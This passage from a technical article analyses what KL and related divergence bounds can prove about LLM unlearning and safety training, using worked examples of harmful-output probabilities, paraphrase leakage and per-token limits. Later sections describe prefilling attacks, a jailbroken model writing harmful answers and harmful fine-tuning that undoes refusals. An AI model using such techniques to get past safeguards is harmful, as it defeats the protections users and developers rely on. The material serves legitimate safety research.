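Reducing p from 0.20 to 0.19 requires a divergence of approximately 0.00031 nats, and the exact minimum is 0.00032 whichever direction the divergence is measured in. The required divergence grows with the square of the reduction, so lowering p by two percentage points takes about four times as much divergence as lowering it by one.

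The formula is inaccurate for the large cuts that serious unlearning requires. For a cut from 0.2 to 0.1, it gives 0.031 nats, while the exact minimum is 0.037 for KL(Q‖P) and 0.044 for KL(P‖Q). For a cut from 0.2 to 0.0001, it gives 0.125 nats, which is just over half the exact minimum for KL(Q‖P) and less than a tenth of the exact minimum for KL(P‖Q).

Solving the formula for the change in p shows that a KL budget of B nats allows p to fall by about √(2Bp(1 − p)). Pinsker's inequality, mentioned in the previous section, gives a limit of √(B/2) for every p. The two agree at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.01 Pinsker's limit is about five times as large, so it is still valid but too loose to be very informative for prompts on which harmful output is already rare.

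*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) proves a result about KL budgets that also covers updates restricted to certain kinds of change. It treats a model as a combination of component distributions, called subagents or personas. The model's log-probability for an outcome is a weighted average of the components' log-probabilities, plus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. An update changes these weights, so the model can change only in directions set by the components.

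They first show that, for small changes, KL(Q‖P) is about half the average squared log-ratio between the models, so a budget of B limits the root mean square of the log-ratio to about √(2B). They then show that the largest possible fall in the probability of a harmful set is this limit multiplied by a number that measures how well the available directions can separate harmful outcomes from harmless ones. That number is the length of a function's projection onto the space of available directions, where the function equals 1 − p on harmful outcomes and −p on the others.

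If every direction is available, the projection is the function itself, whose length is √(p(1 − p)). The largest fall is then √(2Bp(1 − p)), as in the small-change formula. With fewer directions, the same budget allows a smaller fall.

In the three-response example, suppose training can only make refusals more or less likely relative to the other two responses, so the probabilities of general safety information and harmful instructions always change by the same factor. The projection then has length 0.2, compared with 0.4 if every direction were available. The same divergence therefore achieves half the reduction, and the same reduction requires four times the divergence. Lowering the probability of harmful instructions from 0.20 to 0.19 also lowers that of safety information from 0.30 to 0.285, and requires a divergence of 0.00125 nats instead of 0.00031.

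Lee and colleagues use their result to argue for first drawing out an "anti-aligned" persona, for example by training the model to produce the unwanted output, and then suppressing it. They prove that this can reduce bad behaviour strictly more than only reinforcing good behaviour under the same divergence budget, provided the persona adds a new direction that helps to distinguish harmful outcomes from harmless ones. Any new direction with that property would help in the same way, whether or not it is a persona. The comparison also leaves out the divergence used to draw out the persona. If the available directions already include the two-factor update, adding the persona allows no further reduction.

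A related theorem by Lee and colleagues concerns developers who strengthen a benevolent persona while keeping the whole model close to the original. If the added weight would by itself move the model beyond the divergence limit, and the developer doesn't reduce the weight of other personas aligned with the benevolent one, then the weight of at least one opposing persona must rise to offset it.

These results assume a finite set of outcomes, each with a probability above zero before and after the update, and they hold only for small changes. They therefore support the claim that a tight KL budget restricts modest reductions in harm, but they don't cover a 2,000-fold reduction or complete removal. Lee and colleagues call the analysis a theoretical baseline and say that the personas don't have to correspond to anything identifiable inside a real model.

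### What a measured divergence can prove

The exact minima can rule out claims of suppression. If the divergence measured on a hazardous prompt is below the minimum for some ε, the probability of harmful output on that prompt cannot have fallen to ε. For p = 0.2, the lowest harmful-output probabilities consistent with given divergences are as follows.

| Divergence (nats) | Lowest ε if this is KL(Q‖P) | Lowest ε if this is KL(P‖Q) |
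|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.146 | 0.148 |
| 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.065 |
| 0.2 | 0.0046 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.00055 |

A developer who reports a KL(Q‖P) of 0.05 on this prompt cannot also claim to have reduced harmful output to 1%. The divergence must be measured on the hazardous prompt itself, because an average over mostly benign prompts can be tiny even if the model changed greatly on the few hazardous ones.

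The reverse inference fails. A divergence of 0.223 nats is enough to remove harmful output completely when p = 0.2, but it is also exactly what it costs to raise the harmful-output probability from 0.2 to 0.5 in the cheapest way:

0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.223.

KL divergence doesn't record whether the change made the model safer or more dangerous.

An update can also produce the same amount of divergence without reducing harmful output. Suppose the original model formats 80% of both its harmful and harmless answers as lists, and an update makes it use lists every time. Conditioning on an event with probability 0.8 gives a divergence of −ln 0.8 = 0.223 nats, but the model gives harmful instructions exactly as often as before. A developer who wants to show that harmful output fell therefore has to estimate ε from the updated model's responses, whatever the measured divergence.

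## Which direction of divergence supports which claim

A limit on divergence can still support narrower claims about an update. Which claims it supports depends on the order of the two models and on whether the reference is the original model or the hazard-free one.

For any two models A and B, a limit on D∞(A‖B) sets an upper bound on A's probabilities and a lower bound on B's. Applying this to Q and P, and to Q and R, in both orders gives four guarantees.

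| Guarantee | For every set of responses S | Claim it supports | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| D∞(Q‖P) ≤ k | Q(S) ≤ e^k · P(S) | No output became much likelier | Harmful output as common as before |
| D∞(P‖Q) ≤ k | Q(S) ≥ e^(−k) · P(S) | Nothing the original did was lost | New outputs the original almost never gave |
| D∞(Q‖R) ≤ k | Q(S) ≤ e^k · R(S) | Harm is nearly as rare as in R | Loss of some of R's useful answers |
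| D∞(R‖Q) ≤ k | Q(S) ≥ e^(−k) · R(S) | R's behaviour is retained | New outputs R almost never gives |

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to unlearn chemical weapons knowledge and worries that this has made it more likely to write malware. A limit of k = 0.1 on D∞(Q‖P) means that the updated model is at most about 1.1 times as likely as the original to give any particular response. If the original wrote working malware for some prompt once in a million responses, the updated model does so at most 1.1 times in a million. The same limit is no evidence that the unlearning worked. If the original gave nerve-agent instructions 20% of the time, the updated model may give them between 11.6% and 22.1% of the time.

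A limit on D∞(P‖Q) restricts how much less likely the update can make any of the original model's answers. If the original recommended the right antidote in 30% of its responses to a question about nerve-agent poisoning, the updated model still does so in at least 27.1%. The same limit prevents the update from reducing harmful output below 18.1% on the prompt that asks for instructions.

A limit on D∞(Q‖R) doesn't depend on the original model. If R gives usable instructions once in 10,000 responses to a prompt, the updated model gives them at most 1.1 times in 10,000, even if the original gave them 20% of the time. Of the four guarantees, only this one can support a claim of strong suppression, and only if R itself is safe on that prompt.

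If R explains how nerve agents block an enzyme in 40% of its responses to a biology question, a limit on D∞(R‖Q) means that the updated model does so in at least 36.2%. But the limit determines where only 90.5% of the updated model's probability goes, and the remaining 9.5% could all go to instructions that R never gives.

### What the KL versions lose

Each guarantee has a KL counterpart. A model's log-loss on a response, which ordinary language-model training minimises, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives that response. KL(P‖Q) is how much higher the updated model's log-loss is than the original model's, on average, over responses drawn from the original model. A value of 0.1 nats means that the updated model gives those responses about 10% less probability than the original does, taking a geometric average. KL(R‖Q) is the same quantity with the hazard-free model in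 place of the original.

Average loss is a reasonable measure of whether a model has kept its general behaviour, but we can infer little from it about rare outputs. The table shows how much the probability of a single output can change under a divergence limit of 0.1.

| Limit of 0.1 on | A one-in-a-billion output may rise to | An answer given 1% of the time may fall to |
|---|---|---|
| D∞(Q‖P) | 1.1 in a billion | 0 |
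| KL(Q‖P) | 0.68% | 0 |
| D∞(P‖Q) | 9.5% | 0.90% |
| KL(P‖Q) | 9.5% | 1 in 6 million |

Under KL(Q‖P) ≤ 0.1, the probability of a harmful output can rise from one in a billion to 0.68%, a factor of 6.8 million. The output's log-ratio is then ln(6.8 million) ≈ 15.7, but KL(Q‖P) weights this by the output's probability under the updated model Q, so it adds only 0.107 nats. All other outputs become slightly less likely, which subtracts about 0.007 nats and brings the total to 0.1. A user who asked 100 times would have a 49% chance of seeing the harmful output at least once.

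KL(P‖Q) is even worse at limiting increases, because it gives the new output almost no weight. The 0.1 nats come entirely from the small loss of probability on everything else. Vyas and colleagues make a related point about total variation in copyright cases, where a 1% loss of quality may be tolerable but copying protected text 1% of the time very likely is not.

KL(R‖Q) has the same weakness, which matters more for unlearning because the outputs that are very unlikely under R are the ones the developer wants to prevent. In *Temper-Then-Tilt*, Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026) call the KL divergence from the retain distribution to the updated model the Retain Error, and note that it can be small even when the model still leaks the forget set. They therefore add a Forget Error, which is the absolute difference between an output's probability under the retain distribution and its probability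 under the updated model, averaged over outputs drawn from the forget distribution.

Their theory gives different guarantees for the two errors. They analyse a method that reweights the original model's outputs with a classifier trained to tell retain examples from forget examples. As the classifier approaches the best possible one, the Retain Error shrinks in proportion to the classifier's excess loss. Their bound on the Forget Error shrinks more slowly and contains an extra factor, the peak density of the forget distribution. They also construct a case in which some dependence on that peak is unavoidable. A good classifier and a small Retain Error are therefore weak evidence of a small Forget Error when the model has memorised the forget set almost word for word.

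Some guarantees average over prompts as well as responses. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) bounds the expected KL divergence over the data distribution rather than the divergence on each example, so the bound allows a large change on a few hazardous prompts.

### Getting a bound on harmful output back from KL

A KL limit does restrict rare outputs if the log-ratio hardly varies from one response to another. Vyas and colleagues prove this for their copyright setting. Let κ be the limit on KL(Q‖R), and consider ln(Q(y)/R(y)) for a response y drawn from Q. They call a random quantity concentrated if it stays within a fraction c of its mean except with probability δ. (They write ε for the fraction and use base-2 logarithms.) If the log-ratio is concentrated in this sense, then for every set of responses S,

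Q(S) ≤ e^((1+c)κ) · R(S) + δ.

The bound follows from splitting S into two parts. For responses whose log-ratio is at most (1 + c)κ, Q is at most e^((1+c)κ) times R, so their total probability under Q is at most the first term. The remaining responses in S have larger log-ratios, and all responses with log-ratios that large have total probability at most δ under Q. The argument only needs to limit unusually large log-ratios, so a developer need not worry about unusually small ones.

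With κ = 2, c = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁶ and R(H) = 10⁻⁹, the bound on the probability of harmful output is 2 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁶, or about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from δ. Vyas and colleagues compare the result to the relaxed form of differential privacy. Here, δ is extra probability that the bound allows, and all of it could be harmful output.

In the one-in-a-billion example in the table above, the log-ratio is not concentrated. It averages 0.1 but is 15.7 for the harmful response. Unless c is very large, δ must be at least 0.0068 to cover that response, so the lemma gives a bound of 0.68%, which is correct but no tighter than what the KL limit already implied.

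A developer can check concentration by sampling. If the developer draws n responses from Q and finds no large log-ratio among them, δ is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that δ is at most 10⁻⁶ takes about three million responses. A direct test for a harmful output of the same rarity would take roughly as many. The advantage of the log-ratio is that a computer can calculate it from the two models' probabilities without anyone judging whether a response is harmful, though this requires a working R.

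The lemma holds for any two models, so exchanging roles gives a floor. If KL(P‖Q) ≤ κ and ln(P/Q) is concentrated over the original model's responses, then

Q(H) ≥ e^(−(1+c)κ) · (p − δ),

which has the same form as the floor for a limit with slack. An update that suppresses harmful output strongly escapes this floor because its log-ratios vary so much. The cheapest cut from 0.2 to 0.0001 gives a log-ratio of 7.6 on a fifth of the original's responses and −0.22 on the rest, so concentration fails for any useful δ.

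### Why a large divergence doesn't prove suppression

The list-formatting example in the previous section produced 0.223 nats of divergence without suppressing any harmful output. Harmful output can remain as common as before even when the divergence is infinite.

Suppose a model gives harmful instructions 20% of the time, in 1,000 equally likely wordings, so each has probability 0.0002. An update deletes one wording and multiplies the probability of each of the others by 1000/999, so the model still gives the instructions 20% of the time. Yet KL(P‖Q) and D∞(P‖Q) are infinite, because the deleted wording has positive probability in the original model P and zero probability in the updated model Q.

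KL(Q‖P) can also mislead, although its value of only 0.0002 nats here might seem to give the right warning. It fails under a different update, in which Q cuts 999 of the wordings to one in a billion each and moves their probability to the one that remains.

| Update | KL(Q‖P) | KL(P‖Q) | Harmful-output probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one wording, raise the other 999 | 0.0002 | infinite | 0.2 |
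| Cut 999 wordings, keep one | 1.38 | 2.44 | 0.2 |
| Cheapest cut to 0.0001 | 0.22 | 1.34 | 0.0001 |

An update that keeps only a single wording produces more KL divergence in both directions than an update that reduces harm 2,000-fold, even though the first update doesn't reduce harm at all. No threshold on either KL divergence could therefore separate the two updates correctly.

The example is artificial, but real unlearning can go wrong in a similar way. Many methods lower the probability of specific answers in the forget set. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) analyzes how the simplest such objective changes next-token probabilities, assuming that training lowers the target token's score and leaves the gaps between the other tokens' scores unchanged. The other tokens then keep their relative probabilities, so erasing a target that had probability t raises a synonym's probability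 from s to s/(1 − t). For example, if the target had probability 0.6 and its closest synonym 0.3, the synonym rises to 0.75.

This is the two-factor update from the previous section, applied to a harmful set that is far too small. Most of the outputs that were likely but outside the set mean the same thing as those inside it.

Several papers report the effect in trained models under different names. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) calls it the squeezing effect and compares two methods that lower the probability of forget-set answers, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO). NPO is designed to avoid the severe damage to the model that gradient ascent tends to cause. Under NPO, probability moved to likely rephrasings of the original answer and stayed there, and the model's outputs remained considerably closer in meaning to that answer than a retrained model's did.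 Gradient ascent first moved probability to the same likely responses, but the model collapsed as training continued.

*ReLearn* (2025) describes a "probability seesaw", and its examples suggest that the result depends on how many likely alternatives the model had. In a Llama 2 model with several likely next tokens, NPO made the second most likely token the most likely, which can still lead to a sensitive answer. In a Gemma model with one dominant token, NPO scattered probability over random tokens, which removes the answer but also damages the model's ability to produce coherent text. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), still lists the shift of probability to paraphrases as a significant failure of NPO-based methods.

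Maximising the divergence doesn't solve the problem either. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced NPO, tracked KL(P‖Q) on the forget set during training and found that unlearning worked best at moderate values. Gradient ascent produced very large values as the model collapsed, while the values stayed very small for methods that changed the model too little.

### A removal floor and a preservation ceiling

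Distance from the original model is the wrong target partly because the original is a mixture of things to forget and things to keep. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, an earlier version of *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, measure distance from the unwanted and the wanted material separately. Let p1 be the distribution of unwanted data, p2 the distribution of wanted data, and p the distribution of the training data after editing. They require

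KL(p1‖p) ≥ α and KL(p2‖p) ≤ β,

where α is the removal floor and β the preservation ceiling (their paper writes ε for β). Both divergences average over the fixed distributions, p1 and p2, so they are expected extra log-losses. Data that meet the two conditions are a poor model of the unwanted text and a good model of the wanted text.

They work out exactly which pairs are possible when all three distributions are Gaussian with the same variance. For α at or above KL(p1‖p2), the lowest possible ceiling is

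β = (√α − √KL(p1‖p2))².

If p1 has mean 0, p2 has mean 2 and both have variance 1, then KL(p1‖p2) = 2. Keeping only the wanted data gives α = 2 and β = 0, which meets any removal floor up to 2. A floor of 4.5 requires edited data with mean 3, which overshoots the wanted mean by 1 and gives β = 0.5. The formula holds because KL divergence here is half the squared distance between the means. To get further from 0 than the wanted data, the edited data have to move past 2. The paper proves a similar but more complicated result for exponential families, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussians.

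A floor above KL(p1‖p2) requires data less like the unwanted text than data that never contained any of it, and it's hard to see how that would help with hazardous knowledge. The framework is more useful to developers for deciding how little they can delete. In experiments with Gaussians whose means were close together, achieving half the removal of full deletion required deleting 65% of the unwanted samples at random, but only 18% when deleting those furthest from the wanted data.

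In *Learning What to Forget*, Mohanty, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply the same definition to language-model embeddings, the vectors with which a model represents text, and drop the Gaussian assumption. They prove that, for a fixed number of deletions, deleting the unwanted examples with the highest ratio of unwanted to wanted density is best for both removal and preservation. In practice, they estimate this ratio with a classifier. They state that their method selects data for retraining or a later unlearning step and does not itself edit a model.

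The link from edited data to a model's behaviour comes from a result on log-loss. Take a predictor h that is optimal for the edited data, and predictors h1 and h2 that are optimal for the unwanted and wanted data. Allouah and colleagues show that

- on unwanted data, the loss of h exceeds that of h1 by at least α − d1, and
- on wanted data, the loss of h exceeds that of h2 by at most β − d2,

where d1 is the KL divergence between the inputs in the unwanted and edited data, ignoring the outputs, and d2 is the same for the wanted data. The subtraction is needed because a predictor answers questions and doesn't choose which ones people ask.

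The subtracted d1 can cancel the whole removal guarantee. Suppose question-answer pairs about nerve agents make up 10% of a training set, and a developer deletes 99% of them at random. KL(p1‖p) rises from 2.3 to 6.8 nats, and KL(p2‖p) falls from 0.105 to 0.001. Both conditions appear well satisfied, but an optimal predictor would answer the questions exactly as before, because the surviving examples pair the same questions with the same answers. All 6.8 nats come from how rarely the questions now appear, so d1 equals α and the guaranteed increase in loss is zero.

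A real model learns less from fewer examples, so deleting many of them may still help, but experiments by Allouah and colleagues suggest that this can require deleting most of them. They deleted profane comments from the training data of a toxicity classifier, and it still caught about 88% of profane comments until they had deleted at least 80% of the profane examples.

### Comparing whole error curves

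In *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, Pandey and Kulkarni (2026) replace the two KL conditions with conditions on the observer's two error rates in the guessing game from differential privacy. A trade-off curve shows the lowest achievable rate of one error for each rate of the other, and the curve is lower when the two distributions are easier to tell apart. Removal requires the curve for edited and unwanted data to lie on or below a chosen benchmark curve, and preservation requires the curve for edited and wanted data to lie on or above a second benchmark curve.

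A natural benchmark is the curve for two Gaussians with variance 1 and means a fixed distance apart, written a for removal and b for preservation. If the wanted and unwanted data are Gaussians whose means lie Δ standard deviations apart, the frontier is the line a = Δ + b. In the example above, Δ = 2, b = 1 and a = 3. The KL divergences are then 3²/2 = 4.5 for removal and 1²/2 = 0.5 for preservation, so the two frameworks have the same frontier for Gaussians.

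Outside the Gaussian case, the curves contain more information. Pandey and Kulkarni prove that their conditions imply the KL conditions, with α and β equal to the KL divergences of the benchmark pairs, and they also derive bounds on total variation. In the example, the total variation distance between the edited and unwanted data is at least 0.87, and the distance between the edited and wanted data is at most 0.38. Total variation limits how much the average of any bounded score can change, but a few very improbable examples can dominate an average log-loss.

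A preservation benchmark improves on a KL limit most for rare outputs. When the definition is applied to models, R replaces the wanted data and Q replaces the edited data. If R gives a harmful output once in a billion responses, a preservation benchmark with b = 1 limits the updated model to about three in ten million. The corresponding KL condition, KL(R‖Q) ≤ 0.5, would allow harmful outputs in up to 39% of responses. A developer can also use the curve of a ratio limit with slack as the benchmark. The preservation condition then gives Q(H) ≤ e^k · R(H) + δ without a separate assumption about concentration.

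The conditions also combine across kinds of data. If a developer edits text and images separately and treats the two as independent, the combined Gaussian benchmark is the square root of the sum of the squared benchmarks, so b = 1 for each gives about 1.41 for the pair.

### Both frameworks on the paraphrase example

Neither framework was built for model outputs, but the example of the 1,000 wordings shows what their removal conditions would prove about outputs. Let p1 be the uniform distribution over the harmful wordings, and let p2 be the distribution of the original model's harmless responses, in their original proportions. Q replaces the edited data. The total-variation columns replace the trade-off curves, since the total-variation distance between two distributions is one minus the smallest possible sum of the two error rates of a test that tells them apart.

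| Model | KL(p1‖Q) | Total variation from p1 | KL(p2‖Q) | Total variation from p2 | Harmful-output probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| One wording deleted | infinite | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 999 wordings cut, one kept | 13.8 | 0.999 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Cheapest cut to 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Deleting a single wording satisfies any KL removal floor but barely changes the hypothesis-testing measure. The deleted wording helps the observer only in the one case in 1,000 where it turns up, so the trade-off curve moves by at most 0.001 and the total variation stays at 0.80. A version that keeps only one wording, however, meets the removal requirement in both frameworks. An observer can tell it from p1 almost perfectly, because p1 spreads its probability over 1,000 wordings and Q concentrates on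 one. By the KL measure, this version achieves more removal than the update that actually suppressed the instructions.

With p2 as the target, the Forget Error of Block and colleagues equals the probability of harmful output divided by 1,000 in every row, so it has one advantage, which is that it falls only when that probability falls. But its size is misleading because it also depends on how much the wording varies. The original model gives the instructions a fifth of the time and has a Forget Error of 0.0002, which would be 0.2 if the model always used the same wording.

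In this example, the preservation conditions are the ones that limit harmful output. Since p2 contains no harmful responses, any probability that Q gives to H is taken from p2's responses, and KL(p2‖Q) ≤ β implies Q(H) ≤ 1 − e^(−β). To guarantee a harmful-output probability of at most 0.0001 this way, β would have to be about 0.0001 nats. Changing the share of refusals among the harmless responses from 50% to 51% already produces a divergence of 0.0002 nats.

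The removal condition works if the developer groups the responses into harmful and harmless before measuring the divergence. KL(p1‖Q) then equals −ln Q(H), which is 1.61 for the first three models and 9.21 for the last, and requiring it to be at least α is equivalent to requiring Q(H) ≤ e^(−α). But grouping the responses requires a judge that recognises every harmful wording, and a developer with such a judge could instead count how often the updated model produces harmful responses.

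## Limits per token and limits on whole responses

The limits so far apply to complete responses, but a language model outputs probabilities one token at a time, and developers often measure and limit divergence at that level. Small changes to each token's probabilities can add up to a large change in a 200-token answer. A per-token figure therefore means little without the length of the responses and the prefixes (the text before each predicted token) on which the developer measured it.

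### The chain rule

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Averaging over the updated model's responses gives the chain rule:

KL(Q‖P) = Σₜ E[ KL(Q(token t | prefix) ‖ P(token t | prefix)) ], with prefixes drawn from Q.

In both directions, the prefixes come from the model named first, so for KL(P‖Q) they come from P. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) credits the rule to a textbook by Cover and Thomas. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) states it for language models and includes the end-of-text symbol in the sum, since an update can also change when the model stops.

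An average divergence of only 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.2 nats over 200 tokens. A KL(Q‖P) of 0.2 nats is enough to cut harmful output from 20% to 0.5%.

A per-token limit also guarantees less for longer responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* bounds how much the average similarity between two responses from the same model can differ from one model to another. If the mean KL per token stays fixed, the bound grows with the square root of the response length, and it is informative only while the total KL is below one nat. For a 200-token response, the mean must therefore be below 0.005 nats per token.

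### A log-ratio limit on every token

Suppose a developer guarantees that, after any prefix, no token's probability changes by more than a factor of e^0.05, or about 5%. Over 200 tokens, these changes can multiply to a factor of e^10, making a complete response up to about 22,000 times more or less likely. On its own, this guarantee would barely block unlearning, since cutting a response's probability from 0.2 to 0.0001 needs a response-level k of only 7.6, which is below the limit of 10. It would also barely protect against new harm, because a harmful response's probability could rise from one in a million to about one in 45.

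That estimate understates the protection and overstates the unlearning. A response changes by the full factor only if all 200 tokens move by the maximum in the same direction. But the probabilities at each step must add up to one, so some tokens become less likely whenever others become more likely, and a typical response contains both kinds. A token with a probability well above one half cannot fall by the full 5%, because its alternatives would have to rise by more than 5% to make up the difference. The same is true of any group of tokens, so over 200 tokens, the responses that change by the full factor have a combined original probability below 10⁻⁵⁷.

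For larger sets of responses, the chain rule gives a much tighter limit. If every log-ratio at a step lies between −k and k, the KL divergence at that step is at most about k²/2, which is 0.00125 nats here. The divergence over the whole response is then at most 0.25 nats in either direction. This limit on KL(P‖Q) means that a 20% rate of harmful output cannot fall below 2.6%.

A standard result on combining differentially private steps improves on this by identifying the worst case, in which every token is nearly a coin flip and the update shifts the probabilities of each flip by the full amount. The last two columns of the table give approximate values for that case.

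| Tokens | Largest factor for a single response | Harmful output at 20% may fall to | A one-in-a-million output may rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 | 14% | 2.6 in a million |
| 200 | 22,000 | 6% | 25 in a million |
| 2,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 0.1% | 0.6% |

For a 200-token response, the per-token guarantee rules out serious unlearning of a common harmful answer. At 2,000 tokens, it allows a 200-fold reduction in the probability of such an answer, but it also lets a very rare output become thousands of times more common. The same per-token limit can therefore be too strict for short responses and too loose for long ones. Some methods depend on length in this way by design. The decoding procedure VALID, for example, lets its log-ratio limit grow with the length of the response.

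A limit of 0.05 nats on each token's KL divergence is far weaker than a limit of 0.05 on its log-ratio. Over 200 tokens, the KL limit allows a total divergence of up to 10 nats, about 45 times the divergence needed to remove a 20% risk completely.

### One harmful text and the harmful set

Small changes to the probability of each token can greatly change the probability of a whole text. If an update multiplies the probability of each of 200 tokens by 0.95, the text becomes about 28,500 times less likely. Yet its average log-loss rises by only 0.051 nats per token, which increases its perplexity by about 5%.

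The model may still give the instructions just as often, as in the previous section's paraphrase examples, since the 5% that each original token loses can go to tokens that begin a different wording. The per-token guarantee makes this more likely, because a token that would turn the answer towards a refusal usually has a very small probability at that point, which can also grow by only 5%.

What matters for suppression is therefore how an update changes the choice between continuations that lead to harm and continuations that don't.

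### A two-step example

Suppose a model begins its answer to a dangerous question with "Sure" 30% of the time and "Sorry" 70% of the time. It gives harmful instructions in 90% of the answers that begin with "Sure" and in none that begin with "Sorry". The probability of harmful output is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so suppressing harmful output completely requires a KL(Q‖P) of at least −ln 0.73 = 0.315 nats.

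The cheapest update conditions the original model on giving a harmless response. Harmless answers that begin with "Sure" had a probability of 0.03, and those that begin with "Sorry" had 0.70. Dividing by 0.73 gives 0.041 and 0.959. The first token then contributes

0.041 ln(0.041/0.3) + 0.959 ln(0.959/0.7) = 0.220 nats.

After "Sure", the probability of a harmless continuation has to rise from 0.1 to 1, a divergence of ln 10 = 2.30 nats. But the updated model outputs "Sure" only 4.1% of the time, so the second token contributes 0.095 nats.

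A developer could also change only one of the two tokens.

| Update | First token | Second token | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on a harmless response | 0.220 | 0.095 | 0.315 |
| Never say "Sure" | 0.357 | 0 | 0.357 |
| Change only what follows "Sure" | 0 | 0.691 | 0.691 |

All three remove harmful output completely. Never saying "Sure" requires slightly more divergence than the minimum, but it also discards the harmless answers that begin that way. Leaving the first token unchanged requires more than twice the minimum, because the large correction after "Sure" then applies to 30% of the updated model's responses.

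The same calculation works for responses of any length. Let h(prefix) be the chance that the original model, continuing from that prefix, finishes with a harmless response. The cheapest complete suppression is

Q(token | prefix) = P(token | prefix) · h(prefix + token) / h(prefix).

Each token's probability is multiplied by the factor by which that token changes h, the chance of a harmless ending. "Sure" lowers h from 0.73 to 0.1, so its probability is multiplied by 0.1/0.73. A token that leaves h unchanged keeps its old probability. For a target above zero, harmful endings also count towards h, with a small weight equal to the share of harmful drafts that the rejection sampler described earlier would accept. In practice h is hard to compute because it depends on everything the model might write next, so a developer would have to estimate it from sampled continuations or train a predictor.

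### What the model would do after a harmful prefix

The rule doesn't specify what the model should do after a prefix from which every continuation is harmful, because the updated model never generates such a prefix itself. However, a user might supply one by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here is", and letting the model continue.

Two updates could both lower the probability of "Sure" from 0.3 to 0.0001. The first leaves everything after "Sure" unchanged, while the second also lowers the chance of harm after "Sure" from 90% to 1%.

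| Update | Harmful output if a user prefills "Sure" | KL(Q‖P) | KL(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token only | 90% | 0.3557 | 2.15 |
| Both tokens | 1% | 0.3560 | 3.30 |

KL(Q‖P) is almost the same for both updates, because only one in 10,000 of Q's responses begins with "Sure". The second update adds 1.15 nats to KL(P‖Q), because that divergence is computed over prefixes from the original model, P, which begins 30% of its responses with "Sure".

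A limit on KL(Q‖P) thus lets a developer make the model refuse even after a harmful opening, since doing so adds only 0.0002 nats here. But a developer who uses KL(Q‖P) to check the finished model would hardly notice if this step had been skipped. The difference is clear in KL(P‖Q), so a limit on KL(P‖Q) discourages the more robust update.

### Where safety training changes the model

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that real safety training resembled the first of these updates. They compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained chat versions. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions, and measured the KL divergence from the safety-trained to the base model at each position in those answers. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later.

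Neither of the compared models wrote these prefixes, so summing the per-position values would not give KL(Q‖P) or KL(P‖Q). The measurement shows how much the two models differ when continuing a partly written harmful answer, and they differed very little after the first few tokens. Consistent with this, increasing the number of prefilled harmful tokens raised the safety-trained models' rate of harmful output from near zero to over 50%.

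The base models also behaved much like the "Sorry" branch of the example. Without safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions, but for only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. So raising the probability of an opening refusal was nearly enough to make these models look safe.

The model's predictions also changed most at the first tokens when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful question-answer pairs. Six gradient steps raised its rate of harmful output from 1.5% to 87.9%. This time the fine-tuned model wrote the prefixes and was the first argument of the divergence, so the divergence at each position does correspond to a term of the chain rule.

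More recent measurements show that the early peak is common, but training can move it. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy given a safety instruction in its prompt. On the plain model's responses to 500 harmful examples, a symmetric form of KL divergence between the two spiked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after position 30. Words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", had especially large values, even after accounting for their position. This experiment measured the effect of the safety instruction. The researchers then trained the model to reproduce that effect without the instruction.

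Training for mathematical reasoning also barely changes a model's predictions at most token positions. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba used competition problems to compare the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each model's KL divergence from an equal mixture of the two and cannot exceed ln 2. It was near zero at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. On average, it was highest at the start of the response and rose slightly again towards the end, though individual responses had some large values throughout.

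The few tokens that changed produced most of the improvement. When the team generated text with the base model but took a small fraction of tokens from the trained model, they progressively recovered the trained model's gains in accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, changed many more tokens. An unlearning method that trains on fixed refusals may therefore spread its changes more widely than reinforcement learning would, although this experiment didn't involve unlearning.

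Two papers from 2026 report safety training that affects tokens further into the response. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to write an assessment of the request, then a decision, and then its answer. The divergence between the trained and untrained models is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards.

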